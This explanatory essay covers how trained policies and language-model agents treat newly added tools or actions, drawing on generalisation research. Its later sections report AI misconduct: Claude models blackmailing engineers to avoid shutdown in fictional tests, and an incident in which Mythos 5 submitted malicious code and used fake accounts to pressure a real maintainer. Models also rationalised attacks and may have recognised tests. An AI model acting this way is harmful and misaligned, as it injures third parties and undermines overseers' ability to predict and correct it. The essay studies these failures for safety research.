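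Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and the engineers add a tool called "take_lift" and describe it as reaching the upper floor in two minutes. At the entrance, the model calls some tool 90% of the time, picks the lift in 70% of those calls, and gets the arguments right in 95% of its lift calls, so the robot rides the lift about 60% of the time. If the engineers' description is wrong and the lift goes to the basement, the robot still rides it about 60% of the time, although the lift's true value is −2 instead of 8.

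A tool's description helps only if the model uses it. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) argues that to use unfamiliar tools, a model must understand their documentation rather than remember patterns of calls. If the tools stay the same throughout training, a model can earn full reward by remembering which tool name goes with which kind of request. Its failure to use the descriptions shows only when the tools change.

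Adding a tool to the prompt can also affect how the model chooses among its old tools, as may have happened with Mu, Shen and Shu's web agent.

### Giving a tool its own output

In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead added outputs to the model. Each tool has one new output that opens it and others for the actions inside it, such as a calculator's keys. While writing text, the model chooses among its words and the outputs that open tools. After opening the calculator, it can choose only keys until it presses "=", which returns it to text. The softmax covers only the currently available actions, which has the same effect as an action mask.

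The researchers set the new outputs' starting weights so that selecting an action is about as likely as writing its description. If the description is a single word, such as "calculate", they copy that word's weights, so the new output starts with the same logit as the word. Where the model would have written "calculate" 2% of the time, the word and the new output now each get just under 2%. Hewitt's remedy of averaging all the words' weights would cap the new output at about 0.001% with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Copying also makes the tool more likely where a calculation fits the text, which averaging can't do.

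Even with these weights, a model may rarely open a tool it has never used, so the researchers added *counterfactual* attempts during training. They took an ordinary attempt at a problem, picked a point where "calculate" was a likely next word, forced the model to open the calculator there and let it continue. If no ordinary attempt at the problem earned a reward, the model learned from the difference in reward between each forced attempt and the original. This difference is a rough, single-try estimate of how much opening the calculator would have helped.

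The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Every version could use a calculator. In the first three columns, the model called it by writing text.

| Task | Text calls, after imitating examples | Text calls | Text calls, with forced attempts | Own outputs, with forced attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 56.0 | 80.3 | 64.9 | 78.1 |
| Countdown | 66.7 | 60.7 | 55.2 | 84.3 |
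| Counting digits | 93.0 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| Word problems with large numbers | 34.2 | 33.3 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

In Countdown, the model combines four numbers into an equation that reaches a target, so each result helps it decide what to try next. The dedicated outputs made the biggest difference on this task. In a separate comparison, they raised accuracy from 58.2% to 75.1% on their own and to 80.1% when combined with forced attempts. On the word problems, almost all of the improvement came from the forced attempts.

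Text calls were also sensitive to formatting. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a small change to how the calculator tag was written lowered the overall score of the plain text-call version from about 60% to 49%. The version with dedicated outputs still did well without calculator instructions in its prompt, though its accuracy on Countdown fell from 80.1% to 76.8%.

In another test, the model had to sort hidden numbers using one tool that compared two numbers and another that swapped two. With dedicated outputs, it sorted every list of four correctly. It averaged 5.7 comparisons and 1.9 swaps, close to the theoretical minimums of 4.7 and 1.9.

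When the model started without the copied weights, it almost never used the calculator and came to solve problems in text alone, even though training still included forced attempts. When the researchers copied weights for the calculator's keys but not for the output that opened it, the model made some use of the calculator but received less reward than with all the weights copied.

A likely explanation is that opening the calculator helps only if the model can use the keys. With arbitrary weights for the keys, a forced attempt would usually end in a meaningless calculation, so training would not reinforce opening the calculator. The tool's true value for this policy was low at first, and the model never practised enough to raise it.

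The calculator was available throughout reinforcement learning, so these experiments show how a starting value affects learning, but not how a trained policy treats a tool added later. Yue, Wang and colleagues also left open how best to set the starting weights when new actions are added repeatedly.

### Changing the tools after training

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one set of tools and tested them with others. The agents answered questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. One tool looked up a place's name from its phone number, and another found its coordinates from its name. Many questions required several calls in a row. The researchers replaced all the names and phone numbers with random ones so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

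The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate example solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 880 test questions. For the second, third and fourth rows, the researchers changed one tool at a time and averaged the results over three tools.

| Tools in the test | No training with the tools | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
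|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A tool renamed with synonyms | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| A tool renamed with random characters | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A renamed tool, with the old name now attached to a different function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Twelve medical tools that mirror the old ones | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Lookup tools that work in the opposite order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

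Many questions don't need the changed tool, so the scores in the middle rows understate how often the agents failed on the questions that do.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning relied little on tool names. It lost about 5 points when a tool had a name such as "Tool_c3d8", so it must have been using the description. The agent trained by imitation relied on names much more. Renaming "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name" lowered its accuracy from 82.3% to 66.9%, and 17% of the relevant calls failed. Changing the label for the arguments in the call format made almost no difference to either agent.

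In both the second and fourth rows, the same renamed tool does the job, but in the fourth the old name is also on the list, with a description that rules out its former use. The agent trained by reinforcement learning scored about 22 points lower with the old name present. Mistaken calls to the old tool explain only part of the drop. When the researchers changed the coordinate lookup this way, the agent hardly ever called the old version, but its accuracy was still 73.5%, compared with 91.7% when the old name was gone. It also made fewer calls per question, so it may have been skipping the lookup altogether. An agent can therefore correctly reject an old tool without switching to its replacement.

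In the medical test, every tool name and description was new, but the agent trained by reinforcement learning kept 96% of its original accuracy. Each medical tool had a counterpart among the old ones. For example, one returned the price of a check-up, while its counterpart returned the price of an adult ticket. A plan learned with the old tools therefore still worked once the agent matched them to the new ones.

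The last row shows what happened when such plans stopped working. In training, one tool took a name and returned coordinates, another took coordinates and returned a phone number, and a third took a phone number and returned a name. The test tools instead went from names to phone numbers, from phone numbers to coordinates, and from coordinates to names. Although the tool descriptions explained this, both agents often acted as if the old connections still existed. For the agent trained by reinforcement learning, whether the new tools fitted its old plans therefore mattered more than whether it had seen their names before.

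More training widened the gap between the agent's accuracy with old and changed tools. In the test where an old name had a new function, the agent's accuracy with the ticket-price tool rose from 44.2% after 40 steps of reinforcement learning to 64.3% after 280. Its accuracy on the original task rose faster, so its accuracy with the changed tool fell from 82% to 70% of that level.

Lv and colleagues reduced the imitating agent's losses by changing 30% of its training examples. They reworded tool names and descriptions, and added errors that the model had to correct or report. The agent's relative loss with the misleading ticket-price tool fell from 50% to 4%. Rewording alone reduced it to 15%, so some of the gain came from more varied tool descriptions. The changes also reduced another loss from 28% to 10%. Lv and colleagues report this as a result of the test with reversed lookups, but the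 original figures match the medical test, so this result isn't good evidence that varied training fixes outdated plans.

The researchers did not try this method with reinforcement learning. They also used the same 12 tools for training throughout, so their results don't show whether training with hundreds of tools would have closed the gap. ToolLLM, an earlier system that the survey describes, did well on programming interfaces it hadn't been trained on, but the survey doesn't separate the effect of the number of training tools from other causes.

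### Shortcuts the agent doesn't need

In another test, Lv and colleagues kept all the old tools and added one that did the work of two of them. This test is the closest to opening a lift beside a ramp the robot already uses. The table shows how often each agent called the new tool, apparently as a percentage of all its calls.

| New tool | No training with the tools | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
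|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number from name | 6.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Name from coordinates | 27.7 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Coordinates from phone number | 11.7 | 1.1 | 14.5 |

After imitation training, the agent almost never called the new tools, although they were in the prompt and the original model had called them often. Reinforcement learning made the agent call the first two less often and the third slightly more often. The original model's frequent calls show that pretraining had given the new tools a substantial starting probability, which training with other tools then changed. They aren't evidence that the original model chose tools better, because it answered few questions correctly.

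The accuracy of the trained agents hardly changed, because the old two-step route still worked. The reward didn't depend on the number of calls, so a shortcut was worth little more than the route it replaced. The agent trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used shortcuts, but its average number of calls fell only from 2.68 to 2.49 with the most popular one, and it didn't fall at all with the tool that found phone numbers. Lv and colleagues overstate the change when they conclude from shorter chains of calls that this agent had abandoned its memorized routes.

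An agent has a stronger reason to try another tool when one fails. The researchers made a familiar tool return an error while a substitute was available, and scored how quickly the agent switched, with 1 meaning it switched immediately. Averaged over three tools, the original model scored 0.57, the agent trained by reinforcement learning 0.37 and the imitating agent 0.08. When the error message named the substitute, the scores rose to 0.90, 0.99 and 0.21. Reinforcement learning made the agent better at following a direct suggestion but slower to find an alternative by itself.

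*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Rewarding a model for accurate calls may make it experiment less, which limits how well it handles other tools. Lv and colleagues rewarded correct answers rather than accurate calls, but their agent trained with working tools, so it had little reason to learn to look for substitutes.

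### Whether good conduct carries over

These tests measure competence, but a new tool also gives an agent new ways to do harm, and training that made it behave well with its old actions may not apply to the new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations without tools, but in the tests Claude acted on its own using tools.

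The researchers concluded that this behaviour came mainly from a gap in safety training, rather than from later training accidentally encouraging it. In situations that safety training hadn't covered, Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably including some from science fiction about badly behaved AIs. One piece of evidence is that misbehaviour kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the special training they were testing.

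They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
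| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, Claude was trained only to advise users facing a dilemma, but this still changed what it did when it acted through tools. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit covering other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

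Training on advice reduced misbehaviour only when the answers were good enough. Before training, Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to its starting level. The researchers think that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action alone, though they don't fully understand the mechanism.

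In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to conversations used for safety training, even though the tools were useless for the requests. They also made the instructions at the start of each conversation more varied. The model then improved faster on the tests in which it acted through tools. In the post's introduction, they call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial, but in the results section they describe a small, significant improvement in the rate of learning. Because they changed the tools and the instructions together, the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed.

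Claude already knew how to use tools, and the tests changed the situation as well as the kind of action. The results are therefore evidence that good conduct can carry over from giving advice to acting, but they don't show how Claude would behave with a tool it had never seen. The researchers also tried many versions of their training data against the same tests, so the best scores are higher than they would be on new tests. This makes the broader audit stronger evidence.

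Later experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from a statement of research plans rather than a controlled test. But Lindsey also cites real cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned in May that their tests couldn't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't cover.

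## Whether training predicts what a policy will do with a new action

No set of tests can cover every situation, so developers would like to infer from a policy's training how it will treat a new action. They can do so only if training determines the value the policy assigns to that action and an observer can work out that value before the policy acts.

A policy can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. If the delivery robot stores its values in a table, an observer who knows the starting value can predict the lift's entry exactly, even though training never changed it. If the robot uses a network, the code, data and random seed together determine every weight, and therefore the lift's value, but nobody can work out that value by hand in a large network.

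### Why the training loss leaves the value open

Suppose the lift has its own output, which a mask blocked throughout training. The argument that training can't fix its value has three premises:

1. Training prefers one set of weights to another only if it gives a lower loss.
2. The lift's own weights never affect the loss.
3. Some choice of those weights produces any value one likes for the lift.

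Every value for the lift therefore fits the training equally well. The third premise is easy to check. If the lift's logit is $\phi(s)^\top w$, then the weights

$$w = \frac{v\,\phi(s)}{\lVert\phi(s)\rVert^2}$$

give it the logit $v$. With two features that both equal 1 at the entrance, weights of 4 and 4 give the lift 8, and weights of −1 and −1 give it −2. The training loss is the same in both cases.

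The second premise fails in some designs. Many engineers add *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, to the loss. This pulls the lift's weights, and therefore its logit, towards zero. Training then does determine the logit, but the value is the same whether the lift goes to the upper floor or the basement. In the dueling design, the network subtracts an average that includes the lift's score, so that score affects the loss. But the other parameters can compensate for any change in it, so the network can fit the ramp and the stairs perfectly with any value for the lift.

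A policy that takes descriptions of actions as input has no weights specific to a new action, such as taking a lift. Even so, training may not determine how the policy treats the lift, because scoring rules that agree on every training action, such as "avoid slow routes" and "avoid steep routes", may disagree about the lift.

### How far the starting point and pretraining narrow the range

The first premise is the weakest, because a training algorithm doesn't pick at random among all the weights with the same loss. It starts from initial weights and changes only those with a nonzero loss gradient, so the masked lift's weights keep their initial values. With 100 features of about size 1 and random initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lift's logit has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$, so it is between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time.

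The loss permits any value for the lift's logit, but in practice the range can be tiny. An engineer who knows that range and reads the logits of the ramp and the stairs can then predict how often the robot will take the lift, regardless of how good the lift is.

The calculation is much harder when a network takes the action as an input or has already trained on something else. Researchers then have to measure the range by training several networks in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These models may still behave very differently on other kinds of data.

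One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.3 per day with a $D$ of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2 days. Early case counts can't distinguish these two epidemics, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first and about 5% in the second. When the researchers fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

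They found the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. To test whether pretraining helps, they also trained 30 classifiers from one network pretrained on a large image collection. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| | 50 networks trained from scratch | 30 networks from one pretrained network |
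|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| How often two networks disagree on them | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| The same, for the kinds of object in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| How often two networks disagree on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Pretraining halved the disagreement on ObjectNet, partly because more of the answers were right and two right answers always agree. Some disagreement remained even though these 30 networks shared most of their training.

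Overall accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points for the networks trained from scratch and 0.5 for the others. An observer could therefore predict how many photographs a new network would get right, but not what it would answer for a particular one. Overall accuracy was less predictable on pixelated photographs, where its standard deviation among the networks trained from scratch was 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not help predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

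D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds, then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge how similar two sentences are. Scores on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This correlation varied systematically with the pretraining seed.

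A later study of medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), argues that this variation between seeds calls for stronger evidence before claiming that one model is better than another. All these models classify or score familiar kinds of input, so they are indirect evidence about how policies treat new actions. The ten Q-networks of Rashid and colleagues are closer to that case, and they also diverged from one another.

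### What smoothness adds

Distances between actions can narrow the range of the true value. Suppose the lift is at distance 1 from the ramp, which is worth 5, and at distance 2 from the stairs, which are worth 3, and that the true value changes by at most 2 units per unit of distance. The lift's value must then be within 2 of the ramp's, which is between 3 and 7, and within 4 of the stairs', which is between −1 and 7. Both have to hold, so the lift is worth between 3 and 7.

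For any number of known actions $b$ with true values $q(b)$, a limit of $L$ units of change per unit of distance $d$ gives

$$\max_b\,\big[q(b) - L\,d(a,b)\big] \;\le\; q(a) \;\le\; \min_b\,\big[q(b) + L\,d(a,b)\big].$$

Mathematicians call the two ends the McShane and Whitney extensions. Each is a function that fits the known values and stays within the limit, so narrowing the interval requires further assumptions. *Extending Graph Metrics to Hyperspaces of Vertex Sets* (Jonard-Pérez, Sánchez Pérez and Sanjuan, 2026) uses such extensions to extend a reward function from known cases to new ones.

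The constant $L$ is an assumption, and the known actions give a lower bound on it but no upper bound. If the ramp and the stairs are 1 apart, their values imply that $L$ is at least 2. The records are also consistent with an $L$ of 4, which would widen the interval to between 1 and 9. A basement lift worth −2 at the same distances would need an $L$ of at least 7, so choosing 2 assumes that the lift doesn't go to the basement.

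With the right constant, the interval can show that a new action is worse than the best old one. For example, a lift only 0.5 from the stairs would be worth at most 4, so the robot should prefer the ramp. But the interval can't show that a new action is better than every old one, because its lower end is always a known value minus some amount.

The interval doesn't limit the value the network assigns to the lift. A network that assigns 5 to the ramp and 3 to the stairs may assign 12 or −6 to the lift. The lift's assigned value would have to fall between 3 and 7 only if the network's output never changed by more than 2 per unit of distance, and ordinary training doesn't enforce that.

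### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Training can leave a policy's apparent goal undetermined, just as it can leave the value of a single action undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them for something other than the intended reward. They took the term *goal misgeneralization* from Shah and colleagues, who described further cases in 2022.

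In the game CoinRun, an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent trained in a maze where the reward was always a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had followed colour rather than shape.

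Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still took detours to collect keys it could never use.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives feedback more often. Varied training helps if it separates the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem.

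In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that such levels can be too rare to prevent training from producing a policy with the wrong goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the two goals require different behavior in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it may stop at this policy. For example, a policy with the wrong goal could be accepted if the goals differ in 3% of levels and the tolerance is 5%. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policies the algorithm tends to find.

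In experiments on three maze tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal in two of them until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, while 1% was enough in the third. Alternatively, a second program can choose the training levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. A policy with the wrong goal falls short where the goals differ, so these levels become more common in training. Most versions of this method worked when such levels were too rare for standard training. In the task with keys and chests, however, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of the best possible return were unreliable.

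In all these experiments the surroundings changed and the actions stayed the same, but a new action can also make two goals that matched in training call for different behavior. If every delivery in training ended at the top of the ramp, "reach the recipient" and "reach the top of the ramp" earned the same reward. A robot that had learned the second goal would reject a lift that opens at the recipient's door. Knowing better where the lift goes would only make it reject the lift more reliably. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that when an agent that plans has the wrong goal, a better model of the world can make the outcome worse.

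### Measuring the value before release

Engineers can simulate new actions by locking some known ones during training, unlocking them afterwards and recording what the policy does. Suppose they lock 60 actions and the policy misuses none after they are unlocked. If the true misuse rate were 5%, this result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower than 5%.

This reasoning assumes that the future action resembles a random draw from the same pool. Jain and colleagues' policies did worse with classes of tool that were missing from training, and a lift may differ from the withheld routes as much as a fan differs from a ramp. All 60 results also come from one training run, so they may not apply if the engineers retrain the policy with another seed.

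Training several policies with different seeds shows how much their treatment of a new action depends on the seed. If ten robots trained identically except for the seed assign the lift very different values, training did not determine its value. D'Amour and colleagues call their own test conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the models that fit the data. Agreement among the robots is therefore weaker evidence that training determines the value than disagreement is that it does not.

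An ensemble can also be good at predicting the value a policy will assign to an action and still be useless for estimating the action's true value. In CoinRun, the agents learned the same wrong goal with every seed. Someone who had watched nine of them could have predicted that the tenth would run past the coin, but would have been wrong to conclude from their agreement that running past it was a good idea.

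The most direct way to predict how a trained policy will treat a new action is to read the value the network assigns to that action before the agent acts. This works only for the states that someone thinks to test, and the new action may take the agent to untested states.

A critic's value estimates can mislead someone trying to predict what a policy will do. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to states at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. Based on the critic's values, the agent would be expected to stop at the wall, but it ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had helped to train the policy, but it doesn't choose the actions, and the two networks had generalized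 differently from the same experience.

### Asking the model

A language model can also answer questions about an action before taking it. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, led to a test of how much such answers reveal. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cybersecurity exercise in July. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

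The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the moment just before the malicious submission. In long tasks, software regularly condenses the model's record into a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue, while another program simulated the outside world's responses, or asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the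 task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. With all 16 and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

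A question changes the model's input, so in reinforcement-learning terms it puts the policy in a different state from the one where it could carry out the attack. Training can make the right answer to the question likely without making the attack unlikely. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they had too little information about the training to check.

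The model's reasoning during the attack was also an unreliable guide. Across the models, 11% to 57% of attacks included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting it. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

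The experiment is a limited test of whether asking a model reveals what it will do. The questions were about the target and the rules, and asking the model to predict its own behaviour instead might have worked better. The attack also used tools the model already knew how to operate. But if a model's answers don't reliably predict how it will use familiar tools, there is little reason to rely on them for a new one.

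### What good conduct with few options shows

New actions matter particularly to safety researchers. A policy may behave well because it rates harmful actions low or because it has had no effective way to do harm, and its behavior doesn't show which is true while the harmful action is unavailable.

Suppose the robot's engineers think it equally likely that the robot would never take a dangerous shortcut through a crowded ward, or that it would take it on one delivery in ten. While the door to the ward is locked, a thousand deliveries without the shortcut leave the odds even, because the robot couldn't have taken it in either case. With the door open, a robot that takes the shortcut one time in ten would complete 30 deliveries without it only 4% of the time. Thirty such deliveries would therefore raise the probability that the robot never takes the shortcut from 50% to 96%.

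The AISI researchers found something like the locked door in a larger test with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not try, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
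| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5's mostly reflects obstacles such as being unable to create an account. A tool that removed those obstacles could change its behaviour even if its weights stayed the same. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that attacks may have become more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra partly because a more capable model can overcome more obstacles by itself. They treat the stated reasons only as indicative. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its output described the tool results as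 fabricated.

The safety argument is weaker when the old options already included ways to do harm. If the robot could always have cut through a crowded lobby and never did, that is some evidence that it won't cut through the ward either. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the policy generalizes from the lobby to the ward.

Several findings support the view that generalization is regular enough to test. CoinRun agents trained with different seeds learned the same wrong goal, and they learned the right one more often as the training levels became more varied. The performance of Jain and colleagues' policies declined gradually as new tools became less like the old ones. Value estimates often continue in a straight line beyond the training data or, as Kang and colleagues found, fall back towards a constant. Kutasov and colleagues improved how Claude behaved when using tools by training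 it only to give advice.

Researchers found each of these regularities by testing policies on new cases, not by deducing them from the training loss. The regularities are a good reason to expect tests on withheld actions to be informative, but most of these regularities describe average behavior. That is enough for a shop that adds a thousand products and can tolerate some bad recommendations, but not for a robot that could injure someone with its one new action.

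Tests also have to reflect how the policy behaves outside testing. In a separate analysis of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stood out for poor results on evaluations of biased reasoning and recklessness, which matched its real behaviour. But those evaluations targeted conduct that Anthropic had already seen, and the company says it is hard to build evaluations that predict real behaviour.

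Newer models may recognize that they are being tested, a difficulty the CoinRun agents did not pose. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated exercises. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. AISI's researchers could not tell whether these models had become safer or better at recognizing a test.
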